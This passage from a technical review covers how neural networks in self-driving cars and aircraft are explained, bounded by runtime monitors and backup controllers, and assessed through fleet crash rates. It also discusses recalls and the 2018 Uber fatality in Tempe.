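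Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, studied two larger published planners, GTRS and iPad. GTRS gives each possible path separate scores for collisions, traffic lights and other criteria. A feature that responds to a car directly ahead also affected the traffic-light score, probably because cars ahead often stop at lights in the training data. This shortcut could fail when the road ahead is empty or another driver runs the light. In iPad, removing the rear camera did not change the features at all, so the planner apparently did not use it.

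These findings are useful to a developer, but they do not fully explain either planner, and Motzkus and Bernhard accept that nobody can give every feature a clear meaning. Some of the findings could also be made without the features. For example, an engineer could discover an unused camera by disconnecting it and comparing the planned paths.

Flight networks have been studied this way much less. The closest work is a 2019 study in which Gopinath and colleagues searched the ACAS Xu networks for rules of the form "if these ReLUs are on and those are off, the advisory is always the same", and proved some of them with Reluplex. A proved rule is reliable wherever it applies, but it covers only part of the possible encounters.

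### What explanations do for drivers and pilots

An accurate explanation may not help the person who receives it. Koo and colleagues (2015), in *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, tested 64 drivers in a simulator with automatic braking. Some heard what the car was doing ("the car is braking"), some why ("obstacle ahead"), and some both. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing drove worst. Those who heard both drove most safely but liked it less, apparently because they had too much to take in.

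The timing of an explanation can also affect trust. In a study of 32 drivers, Du and colleagues (2019) found that drivers trusted the car more when it explained its actions beforehand than when it explained them afterwards, with no measurable difference in anxiety or workload. When Körber and colleagues (2018) explained to drivers afterwards why the car had asked them to take over, the drivers felt they understood the system better but did not trust it more.

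In all of these studies, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves and made sure they were true, rather than extracting them from a real network. Kaufman and colleagues (2024) instead showed 232 people simulated drives with some false explanations. The errors lowered people's comfort, satisfaction and willingness to rely on the car, even though the driving was identical. That reaction is reasonable if the explanations reveal how the car works, but misplaced if they are only loosely connected to the path it takes.

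Explanations can lead people to trust an AI system too much. Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people answer questions with advice from one, and found that explanations made them more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong. If explanations had the same effect on a driver who is supposed to catch the car's mistakes, they would be worse than no explanation.

Research on pilots has concentrated on planning decisions, which allow more time. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 32 professional pilots to choose where to divert a flight. One kind of support recommended an airport, and another continuously pointed out relevant facts, such as worsening weather, before the pilots had to choose. The continuous support helped the pilots think beyond the system's limits, and they also decided faster when it was combined with recommendations. This suggests that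 pilots may gain more from information they can check themselves than from having a finished recommendation justified to them. The study does not show what would help in a collision encounter, where pilots have seconds.

### Whether to use interpretable models instead

Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that engineers should build models that people can understand directly, rather than explaining opaque ones. An explanation of an opaque model has to be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. Rudin also denied that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. On data with a few meaningful inputs, such as age and number of past offences, short lists of rules often do as well as complex models.

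Interpretable models are harder to build for images. Rudin's group built a classifier that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, and it came close to the accuracy of ordinary networks on photographs of birds. But Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that its measure of similarity could differ from a person's judgment, and that image compression too slight to notice could change the comparisons. Explanations from a model designed to be interpretable therefore need the same tests as any others.

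Partial solutions exist for driving. Lechner and colleagues (2020) kept a car in its lane with a control network of 19 neurons, few enough to study one at a time. Those neurons took their inputs from a conventional image network with tens of thousands of parameters, so the part that recognised the road remained opaque.

The opposing view is that how well a system performs matters more than whether anyone can explain it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked in 2020 whether a cancer patient should prefer a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate or an unexplained AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate. The philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument in 2019, noting that doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. On this view, a car shown to kill fewer people should be on the road even if nobody can explain how it steers.

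Rudin's case for interpretable models is strong in collision avoidance. ACAS Xu has five inputs with clear meanings, and its original table already works and lets an engineer look up any entry. Where the table is too large, decision diagrams like those of Boniol and colleagues can compress it without a neural network. But no interpretable model matches the best networks at recognising pedestrians in camera images, and insisting on one could lead to deaths.

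Hinton's argument depends on knowing the cure rate. The operator of a large fleet of cars can measure the fleet's crash rate, at least for the more common kinds of crash. Testing cannot show that an aircraft meets aviation's target for catastrophic failures, so its maker cannot substitute test results for an explanation.

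## Trials of monitors and backup controllers around a network

Engineers can limit the harm from a network's errors even when they cannot explain the network or test it enough. In a design known as runtime assurance, the network controls the vehicle only while a simpler system could still take over safely. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) presents this design as an alternative to assuring a complex function before it goes into service.

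### How runtime assurance works

The usual design has four parts:

- a complex controller, such as a neural network, that normally controls the vehicle
- a monitor that tracks the vehicle's state, the controller's commands or both
- a switching rule for taking control away from the complex controller
- a backup controller that is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the best-known version, called Simplex, in 2001. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup need not do everything the complex controller does. For example, a backup that can only stop a car may be enough to prevent a crash.

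F-16s already carry a system of this kind to protect their human pilots. When it predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It has saved a number of lives, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

### When to switch

The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. *Certified Control* (2021) defines the recovery region as the states from which the backup can always regain control and keep the vehicle safe. The edge of this region is the switching point. In practice the monitor has to switch slightly earlier, because the network keeps control until the next check. If R is the recovery region and Δ is the time before the backup takes effect, the network may stay in control only if

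x(t + Δ) is in R, whatever the network commands until then

where x is the vehicle's state. A vehicle that starts in R and follows this rule stays safe however bad the network is.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stopped lorry, and the backup controller can brake at 8 m/s². The monitor checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to respond. In the worst case, the network accelerates the car at 3 m/s² for the full 0.3 seconds. The car covers 6.1 metres in that time and reaches 20.9 m/s, so it then needs 20.9² / (2 × 8) = 27.3 metres to stop. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup before the lorry is closer than 33.4 metres.

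On a wet road where the brakes can slow the car at only 4 m/s², the safe distance is 60.7 metres. A monitor set for a dry road would still switch at 33.4 metres, and the car would hit the lorry at about 53 km/h. Setting the monitor for a wet road at all times would avoid this, but it would often interrupt a network that was driving well. This trade-off has no general solution, and *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the switching rule for each use.

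Some designs do not need a verified backup. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks the backup's plan during operation. Before the network's command takes effect, the monitor simulates that command followed by the backup's plan. If the plan ends safely, the system stores it and allows the command. If not, the system carries out the last safe plan it stored. In simulations, this prevented collisions in groups of F-16s under neural network control, although the controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands.

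### NASA's neural flight controls

In 2006, NASA tested neural networks inside such limits on a modified F-15, the NF-15B. The networks kept learning in flight and adjusted the roll, pitch and yaw commands to help the pilot control a damaged aircraft. Engineers simulated damage by locking one of the tail surfaces or changing how the canards, small wings near the nose, responded.

The networks ran on a single computer with no redundancy, so NASA did not rely on their output. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) lists limits on more than a dozen quantities. For example, the aircraft returned to its conventional controls if it flew below 15,000 feet or above 35,000 feet.

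Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe a second safeguard, the floating limiter, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*. It lets the networks' commands move freely within a narrow window, which slowly shifts to follow them. If a command moves too fast, it reaches the edge of the window and the limiter slows it. If it stays at the edge or crosses a fixed outer boundary, the system disengages. The networks could therefore make the large, slow corrections that a damaged aircraft needs, but a fault could not suddenly swing the controls to one side.

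The flights also showed how hard it can be to build a monitor. The team wanted one that would calculate the loads on the airframe, but the flight control computer didn't have enough memory for it. Instead, they flew only manoeuvres with predicted loads below 70% of the design limit. They later concluded that the load model would have been too inaccurate for an onboard monitor anyway.

Learning improved the aircraft's stability after a simulated canard failure, but the networks' weights kept changing as the pilot continued to manoeuvre. The tests are evidence that the safeguards made research flights practical. They covered only a few prepared failures, so they don't show that the networks could handle every kind of damage.

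### Learned controllers in fighter jets

In late 2022, the US Air Force and the military research agency DARPA let learned controllers fly the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16. The aircraft's safety system dates from the late 1990s and, according to The Air Current, monitors more than 200 limits. If the aircraft approaches one, the system disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force's test pilot school, said the system made the AI flights no riskier than ordinary F-16 flights.

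DARPA (2023) reported no major problems on the first flights, though the aircraft's behaviour differed somewhat from the simulations. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the simulated dogfights had no rule against overloading the airframe, and engineers added one before the real flights. During 21 flights before the real dogfights, the pilots never had to take over from the AI. In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other.

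By the rule of three, 21 flights without a takeover are compatible with needing one on up to about 14% of flights. That figure assumes the system did not change between flights, but Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

A sudden handover can also interrupt a manoeuvre that was nearly safe. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gradual alternative on the X-62A in September 2024. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

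command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here h is the smallest safety margin the aircraft would have if the backup took over now, and β sets how early the backup starts to contribute. λ is almost 0 far from any limit, where the pilot has full control, and rises to 1 at the edge of the recovery region. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn.

The aircraft passed all 14 tests, including one in which the pilot tried to fly through a ceiling at 22,700 feet and a floor at 18,700. In another test, the pilot tried to exceed 4 g, and the measured force briefly went a fraction of a g over the limit because the aircraft lagged behind its commands. The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified aircraft with no wind, so a real system needs extra margin. A human pilot flew all the tests, while *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier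 Functions* (2024) had earlier applied similar protection to a neural network, but only in simulation.

Learned controllers have since taken on more tasks. In April 2026, they used an infrared sensor to intercept other aircraft 27 times in eight X-62A flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). A parallel programme tested rules that stop the aircraft from breaching limits set by its users, according to Aerospace Testing International. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a converted fleet F-16, with a pilot aboard who could take control with a switch. In such programmes a person is part of the backup, so the flights do not show how well an automatic backup would work alone.

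For civil aircraft, the FAA's June 2026 final report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, assesses runtime assurance as one way to reduce the risk from learned components. It recommends more research on real-time monitoring and new standards for AI, and concludes that assurance and certification methods still need significant advances. AVSI, an aerospace research group, also leaves open whether Simplex monitors can work for every use of machine learning.

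### Safety nets for ACAS Xu

For collision avoidance, engineers can also correct a network's known errors individually, using a method called a safety net that Damour and colleagues introduced in 2021. They divided a small part of ACAS Xu's range, with fixed speeds, into 304,000 boxes of similar encounters. Verification programs checked whether the network could disagree with the original table anywhere in each box. If the programs could not rule out a disagreement, the system used the table's stored values for that box.

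Christensen and colleagues built a simpler version in August 2026 for two open-source systems related to ACAS X. HCAS advises turns, and VCAS advises climbs and descents. The method has four steps:

1. Train networks to reproduce the table's advisories.
2. Run the networks at every grid point and compare their advisories with the table's.
3. Store the table's advisory wherever the two differ.
4. In flight, round each encounter to the nearest grid point. Use the stored advisory if there is one, and the network's otherwise.

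| System | Grid points | Network correct | Stored exceptions | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS | 2.2 million | 99.65% | About 7,500 | 4.8 MiB |
| VCAS | 36.5 million | 97.77% | About 810,000 | 223 MiB |

The combined system matches the table at every grid point, even if the network is poor, because a worse network only requires more stored exceptions. Computing an advisory takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second on a workstation, and the system has to produce only one per second.

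The guarantee does not cover encounters between grid points. In those cases, the original software interpolates between neighbouring scores, while the safety net rounds to the nearest point. If HCAS's 41 bearings are evenly spaced, rounding can change an intruder's bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. The 2021 version covered whole boxes and did not have this gap. Both versions reproduce any mistakes in the table.

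The safety nets save memory compared with the score tables, but less than a plain list of advisories would. Once the system rounds to grid points, it needs only the best advisory at each point, not the table's scores. A list with one byte per point would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, with no network. Christensen and colleagues estimate that tighter storage would reduce the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB, but the plain list could shrink too. Networks might save more on the full ACAS X tables, which can have about 10,000 times as many states, but nobody has yet built a safety net at that scale.

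The method needs a complete table of correct answers, which pedestrian detection lacks, so a car needs a different kind of protection.

### Safety envelopes for cars

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017. It is a set of rules for keeping safe distances, respecting right of way and driving carefully where the view is blocked. A network can choose any manoeuvre that keeps within the rules, and the car has to respond in a prescribed way when it gets into a dangerous situation. For a car following another, the minimum safe distance is

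d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2c)

Here v is the rear car's speed, w is the front car's, and ρ is the response time. The formula assumes the rear car accelerates at a during the response time and then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than c.

With both cars at 20 metres per second, a half-second response, a = 3, b = 4 and c = 8 m/s², the safe distance is 43 metres. Raising b to 6 cuts it to 24 metres. The shorter distance is just as safe if the rear car can always brake that hard, but otherwise the proof no longer applies. The formula alone also cannot prove how hard other drivers will brake. A large safe distance encourages other drivers to cut in, so developers have a reason to choose optimistic values.

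RSS is designed to keep a car from causing crashes, but a car that follows the rules could still be hit from behind.

Other systems act only when a collision is close. Many ordinary cars have automatic emergency braking, and a 2017 study by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that cars with a warning and automatic braking had about half as many front-to-rear crashes as cars with neither. Waymo has described separate collision-avoidance systems that monitor the road immediately around its cars and can slow or stop them. But the insurance study covered human drivers, and an emergency system may help a network less if both perform poorly in the same situations.

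### Monitors that rely on the same perception

RSS can check a planned manoeuvre only against the road users that the car has detected. If a network fails to detect a pedestrian 30 metres ahead and passes an empty list of obstacles to both the planner and the monitor, the monitor correctly calculates that an empty road is safe, and the car keeps going. A mathematical proof that the monitor is correct does not prevent this, because the error is in the monitor's input.

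This is less of a problem for the X-62A, because conventional instruments measure its altitude, speed and acceleration. A car's main hazards are people and objects, which it has to recognise from sensor data.

One solution is to give the monitor its own perception. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception instead of low-level control, pairing a complex learned system with a simpler one that engineers can verify. The simpler system might look for any solid object in the lidar data without trying to recognise it. It would detect an unfamiliar vehicle that a network cannot classify, but it might also brake for a plastic bag.

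*Certified Control* proposes that the main controller supply evidence for each action, such as lidar readings showing that the lane ahead is clear. The monitor then only has to check the evidence, which is easier than interpreting the scene. The monitor still depends on the lidar, so heavy fog or a faulty sensor could cause both it and the controller to fail.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also hand over control when the network receives an input unlike its training data. The simplest detector uses the network's own confidence, but this can fail. Hein and colleagues showed in 2019 that a ReLU network's confidence generally approaches 100% as an input moves farther from the training data. Far from that data, the network behaves like a single weighted sum, so the gap between its class scores generally keeps growing.

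Better detectors examine the values inside the network. SCALE, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a strong example for photographs. For road scenes, Chan and colleagues published a benchmark in 2021 that tests whether detectors can mark the pixels of unexpected objects, such as animals. The table includes one of the best results on this benchmark, by Delić and colleagues in 2024. False alarms are familiar images or pixels that the detector flags, and misses are unfamiliar ones that it accepts.

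| Detector | Test | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE | Very different photographs | 5% | About 17% |
| SCALE | New but similar categories | 5% | About 60% |
| Network confidence | Road pixels | 72% | 5% |
| Delić and colleagues | Road pixels | 2% | 5% |

The new but similar categories are probably the better guide to driving, where a strange vehicle still looks much like other vehicles. Even a 5% false-alarm rate is far too high for a car, because at ten images a second it would mean one false alarm every two seconds. Reducing this to one an hour would require a rate of about 1 in 36,000. A monitor can wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but a car at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres in half a second.

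Stocco and colleagues tested a failure detector, SelfOracle, on simulated driving in 2020. It predicted 77% of driving failures up to six seconds ahead, which could be enough time to stop.

Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of error, since a network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one, as Guérin and colleagues pointed out in 2023. A monitor that looks only for unfamiliar inputs will not catch the error when the network overlooks a pedestrian in ordinary daylight.

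Uncertainty estimates are meant to cover both cases. One common method trains several networks and treats disagreement between them as a warning. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods of estimating uncertainty on corrupted images. All of them became less reliable as the corruption increased, but groups of networks remained the most reliable.

### Why redundant networks fail together

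Aircraft designers often guard against hardware failures by installing three of a component. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar layout to a hypothetical system that keeps a landing aircraft on the runway's centre line. Networks estimate the aircraft's position and heading from images taken by cameras on the nose and both wings. Having three cameras helps if one lens is dirty, but fog or worn runway markings affect all three.

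Redundancy can lose most of its benefit when two networks find the same scenes difficult. Suppose both networks detect every pedestrian in 99% of scenes, but each misses one in ten in the hardest 1%. Each then misses one pedestrian in 1,000 overall. If their misses were independent across all scenes, both would miss the same pedestrian one time in a million. Because the misses occur in the same 1% of scenes, both miss one time in 10,000, which is 100 times as often, even if their misses are independent within those scenes.

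Geirhos and colleagues found in 2020 that image classifiers with different designs tended to fail on the same pictures, much more often than their accuracy alone would predict. The overlap between the networks' mistakes and people's was only slightly above chance. *Synergistic Simplex* therefore favours backups that use different algorithms or sensors over copies of the same system.

Mobileye applies this reasoning to its test programme. It proposes building one perception system that uses cameras and another that uses radar and lidar, each able to support driving without the other. If they fail independently, engineers can test each against a much weaker target than the combined system has to meet. But, as with programs written by separate teams, engineers cannot learn how often the two systems fail together by testing each one alone.

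## Crash rates of driverless fleets

A fleet on public roads tests the networks, monitors, sensors and vehicles together. Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. Waymo estimates that they were in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas.

### Counting crashes on the same terms

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. Comparing a fleet's rate with that of human drivers is difficult because companies and drivers report different crashes. A 2021 federal order required US operators of automated cars to report almost any physical contact, including a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it causes an injury or more than about $1,000 of damage, and they often fail to report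 even these crashes, including about a third of those with injuries.

Analysts can correct for crashes missing from police records. If the police record one injury crash per million miles but miss 32% of all injury crashes, the true rate is 1/0.68, or about 1.47 per million miles. Analysts can also compare only crashes that are hard to overlook, such as those in which an airbag deploys.

Human benchmarks for robotaxi crash rates also have to count the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver crashed after 100. A robotaxi that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has done no worse than either of them, yet its crash rate would look twice as high as a human rate of one crash per 200 miles.

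Crash rates also vary between districts of the same city. Waymo therefore gives more weight to human crash rates in the districts where its own cars drive most. It leaves freeways out of both the human and Waymo crash rates because its cars have driven few miles on them.

### A rate ratio worked through

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, made its own comparison. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%. These included 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, over 49.96 million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 901,525 crash involvements in 221,992 million miles, excluding freeways.

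Waymo: 64 / 49.96 = 1.28 per million miles

Human drivers: 901,525 / 221,992 = 4.06 per million miles

Rate ratio: 1.28 / 4.06 = 0.315

Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower. A count of 64 typically varies by chance by about √64 = 8, or 12.5%, while the human count is so large that its chance variation hardly matters. The 95% confidence interval is

0.315 × e^(±1.96 × 0.125) = 0.25 to 0.40

This means a reduction of between 60% and 75%, if chance is the only source of error.

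Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, where the same calculation gives an interval of 4% to 56%. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes.

### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo's analysis covers more than five times as many miles as the IIHS study and adds Atlanta. The expected numbers in the table are what average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The overall counts for airbags and injuries are approximate.

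| Type of crash | Expected | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle hit another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

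The reduction in serious injuries is based on three crashes, so the range from chance alone is about 85% to 99%. Waymo also excludes crashes for which it does not yet have a police report. If three of those turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be 90%.

Waymo's researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed papers. Their first comparison, at 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash.

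Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police reports. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles with a benchmark built from more than 500,000 claims (Musselwhite, 2024, *Waymo shows 90% fewer claims than advanced human-driven vehicles*). Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports reductions of 86% and 90% against recent car models with modern safety features, so those features explain little of the gap. The exact percentages are uncertain because Waymo had only nine property-damage claims and even fewer injury claims.

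### The choice of human benchmark

The choice of human benchmark matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues at IIHS estimate 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes multiplies its figure by about 1.5. Much of the remaining difference is probably because Waymo concentrates on the dense districts where its cars drive, while IIHS used a wider area that includes Oakland.

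Waymo's injury rate in San Francisco, 0.67 per million miles, is still lower than the human rate under a benchmark much less favourable to Waymo. The IIHS human rate, corrected for unreported crashes, is about 1.87 per million miles, which would make Waymo's rate 64% lower instead of 90%.

Neither comparison matches all driving conditions. Waymo does not adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS comparison happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes. Waymo's cars may have spent more time on slow streets, where crashes tend to do less harm.

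The human average also includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that a car can crash less often than this average and still be unsafe. A fairer standard might be a sober, attentive driver, but nobody has good data on how many miles such people drive.

### Who supplies the data

Waymo employees wrote the company's papers, and Waymo also took part in the insurance study. The more independent IIHS study found 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's 82%. Waymo publishes its data so that others can repeat the calculations, but even IIHS had to use Waymo's mileage figures. An error in those figures could not easily explain the result, since the true mileage would have to be less than a fifth of the published figure to cancel an 82% reduction.

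Operators also write the crash descriptions, which can affect who appears to have hit whom. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify crashes from these descriptions. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other party in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of them that way.

Jang therefore used the contact points to study rear-end crashes above a minimum severity, across all US operators. Automated cars hit the car in front about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind. Among human drivers, the two types of crash are equally common. The imbalance suggests that automated cars are good at not running into others, although abrupt braking would also increase it by causing them to be hit more often.

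### Empty cars and remote help

Robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. In the IIHS sample, 31 of Waymo's 64 cars were empty. Jang compared driverless crashes from several companies with human crashes of at least moderate severity. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. Counting only crashes in which the driverless car was occupied raised the driverless figure to 44%, which closes about 42% of the gap.

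Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer to the claim that empty cars explain most of the fall in injuries, though they may still explain part of it.

Waymo's cars can also request information from a remote worker in unusual situations. The company argues that the cars are still autonomous and cites an independent audit of the programme. Whether or not the cars count as autonomous, the published crash rate measures the cars and the remote workers together, and nobody outside the company can tell how much higher it would be without the workers.

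### Deaths and the 275-million-mile figure

Waymo's cars have now driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock require if nobody dies. IIHS found no fatal Waymo crashes through the end of 2024, but in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. If that death counts, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

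Excluding the crash because the Waymo was standing still would bias the comparison, since the human benchmark also includes drivers who were hit through no fault of their own.

In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about six over the distance Waymo has driven. One fatal crash for Waymo would be significantly fewer at the 5% level, but two would not. Waymo agrees that it has driven too few miles to draw a separate conclusion about deaths. It instead cites a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In the simulation, its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

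The obstacle is shrinking as the fleet grows. When Waymo was giving about 50,000 rides a week, Koopman's *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* estimated that it might need 20 years without a death to match the average US driver. Waymo has since driven most of the necessary distance in much less time.

### Many software versions in one total

The 271 million miles also cover many software releases and more than one hardware generation. Waymo pools them because smaller groups would give less precise results, and notes that recent driving makes up most of the total.

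The percentages have been steady. Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 94% for serious injuries and 82% for all injuries at 220 million miles, almost the same as the figures three months later. But a running total responds slowly to recent changes. If the injury rate had doubled over the last 50 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%.

At that pace, a release that stays in use for a month covers about 17 million miles. By the rule of three, a month without a death would be consistent with a death rate 16 times the national average. Injuries are easier to monitor. Over the same distance, human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes and Waymo about 11, so a sharp rise would show up within weeks. The fleet's record can therefore reveal a bad update fairly quickly, but only after the cars have driven with it.

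### Other companies

US operators have to report crashes but not miles driven. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and other companies do not, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Amazon's Zoox had ten crashes up to the end of 2024 that IIHS considered possibly police-reportable, but without Zoox's mileage, outsiders can't calculate its crash rate.

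Waymo's crash rate does not show how safe other companies' driverless fleets are. An earlier study, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024), compared crash rates in San Francisco using mileage that companies had reported to California regulators. Waymo crashed less often per mile than human Uber drivers, while General Motors' Cruise crashed much more often. Cruise had driven less than a million driverless miles there, and it took its driverless cars off the road in October 2023.

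Tesla publishes figures for its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) quotes about 1.5 million miles per minor collision, compared with 0.23 million for average drivers. The first figure measures the driver and the system together, because a person has to watch the road and take over when needed. The second covers drivers in general rather than people with similar cars on similar roads. Tesla's robotaxi service began in 2025, after the IIHS study period. A fair crash rate for it would have to separate unsupervised miles from those with a safety monitor.

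Chinese companies such as Baidu run large driverless fleets too. US reporting rules do not cover their cars in China, so a comparison would need their crash definitions, their mileage and human crash rates for the same Chinese cities.

Even the US reports are hard to compare across companies. Waymo recorded its driverless cars as having no operator, while Cruise recorded its cars as having a remote operator. Jang found that a search for crashes with "no operator" from 2021 to 2024 returned 455 from Waymo and one from all other companies combined. Counting crashes after which a car was towed is also misleading, because companies tow cars that cannot restart their automated driving, even after minor damage.

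### From weak networks to a safe fleet

Researchers could not have predicted Waymo's crash rate from laboratory experiments, because a network's error rate does not translate directly into crashes. The fleet data are strong evidence that a system containing fragile, unexplained networks can crash less often than human drivers in its operational design domain, but they do not show which parts of the system account for the lower rate.

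The evidence is weaker for new places. Waymo argues that good results support its process for deciding when a release is ready, and therefore support using that process elsewhere. If nothing else were known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a development method that has succeeded five times out of five would give a 6/7 chance of success in a sixth city. Insurers have a similar problem when they price coverage for a fleet that moves to unfamiliar conditions, because its past claims are only a partial guide.

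Waymo's comparison includes almost no driving in snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The comparison also excludes freeways, although Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) calculated human crash rates for them in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*. Crash rates in ordinary traffic don't measure how well the cars resist attacks, and a successful attack could affect every car with the same software.

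Aviation has no comparable fleet of learned controllers in service, only research aircraft such as the X-62A. Even a fleet as busy as Waymo's would fall far short of the 3 billion failure-free hours that aviation's target requires. At an average of 20 miles per hour, its 271 million miles amount to about 14 million hours, less than half a percent of that total.

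## Recalls and accident investigations

Accident reports and recall filings provide some of the information that a fleet's crash rate leaves out, including how individual crashes happened and dangerous behaviour that hurt nobody. Investigators can use a car's recordings to reconstruct a failure to within a fraction of a second. They rarely learn how common the failure is, because they do not know how often the cars handled the same kind of scene correctly. Most of these documents also do not establish whether a neural network, a hand-written rule or the interaction of the two was at fault.

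In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected accidents and recommends changes but cannot order them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and can order a recall. A company that finds a safety defect must write a recall report and file it with NHTSA, even if the remedy is an over-the-air software update.

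### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's final report, published in November 2019, describes the software in unusual detail.

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when it was travelling at about 44 mph and was about 110 metres away. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and later between "bicycle" and "unknown". It used an object's class to predict its path, and discarded the object's earlier positions whenever the class changed. So although Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, the software repeatedly treated her as a new object that was standing still or moving along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account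 for pedestrians outside a crossing.

The software identified the pedestrian as a hazard in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid braking for false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 mph. If it had braked immediately at 7 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road, it would have slowed to about 17 mph by the time it reached her. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking while its own system was driving, and the safety driver was looking at a phone.

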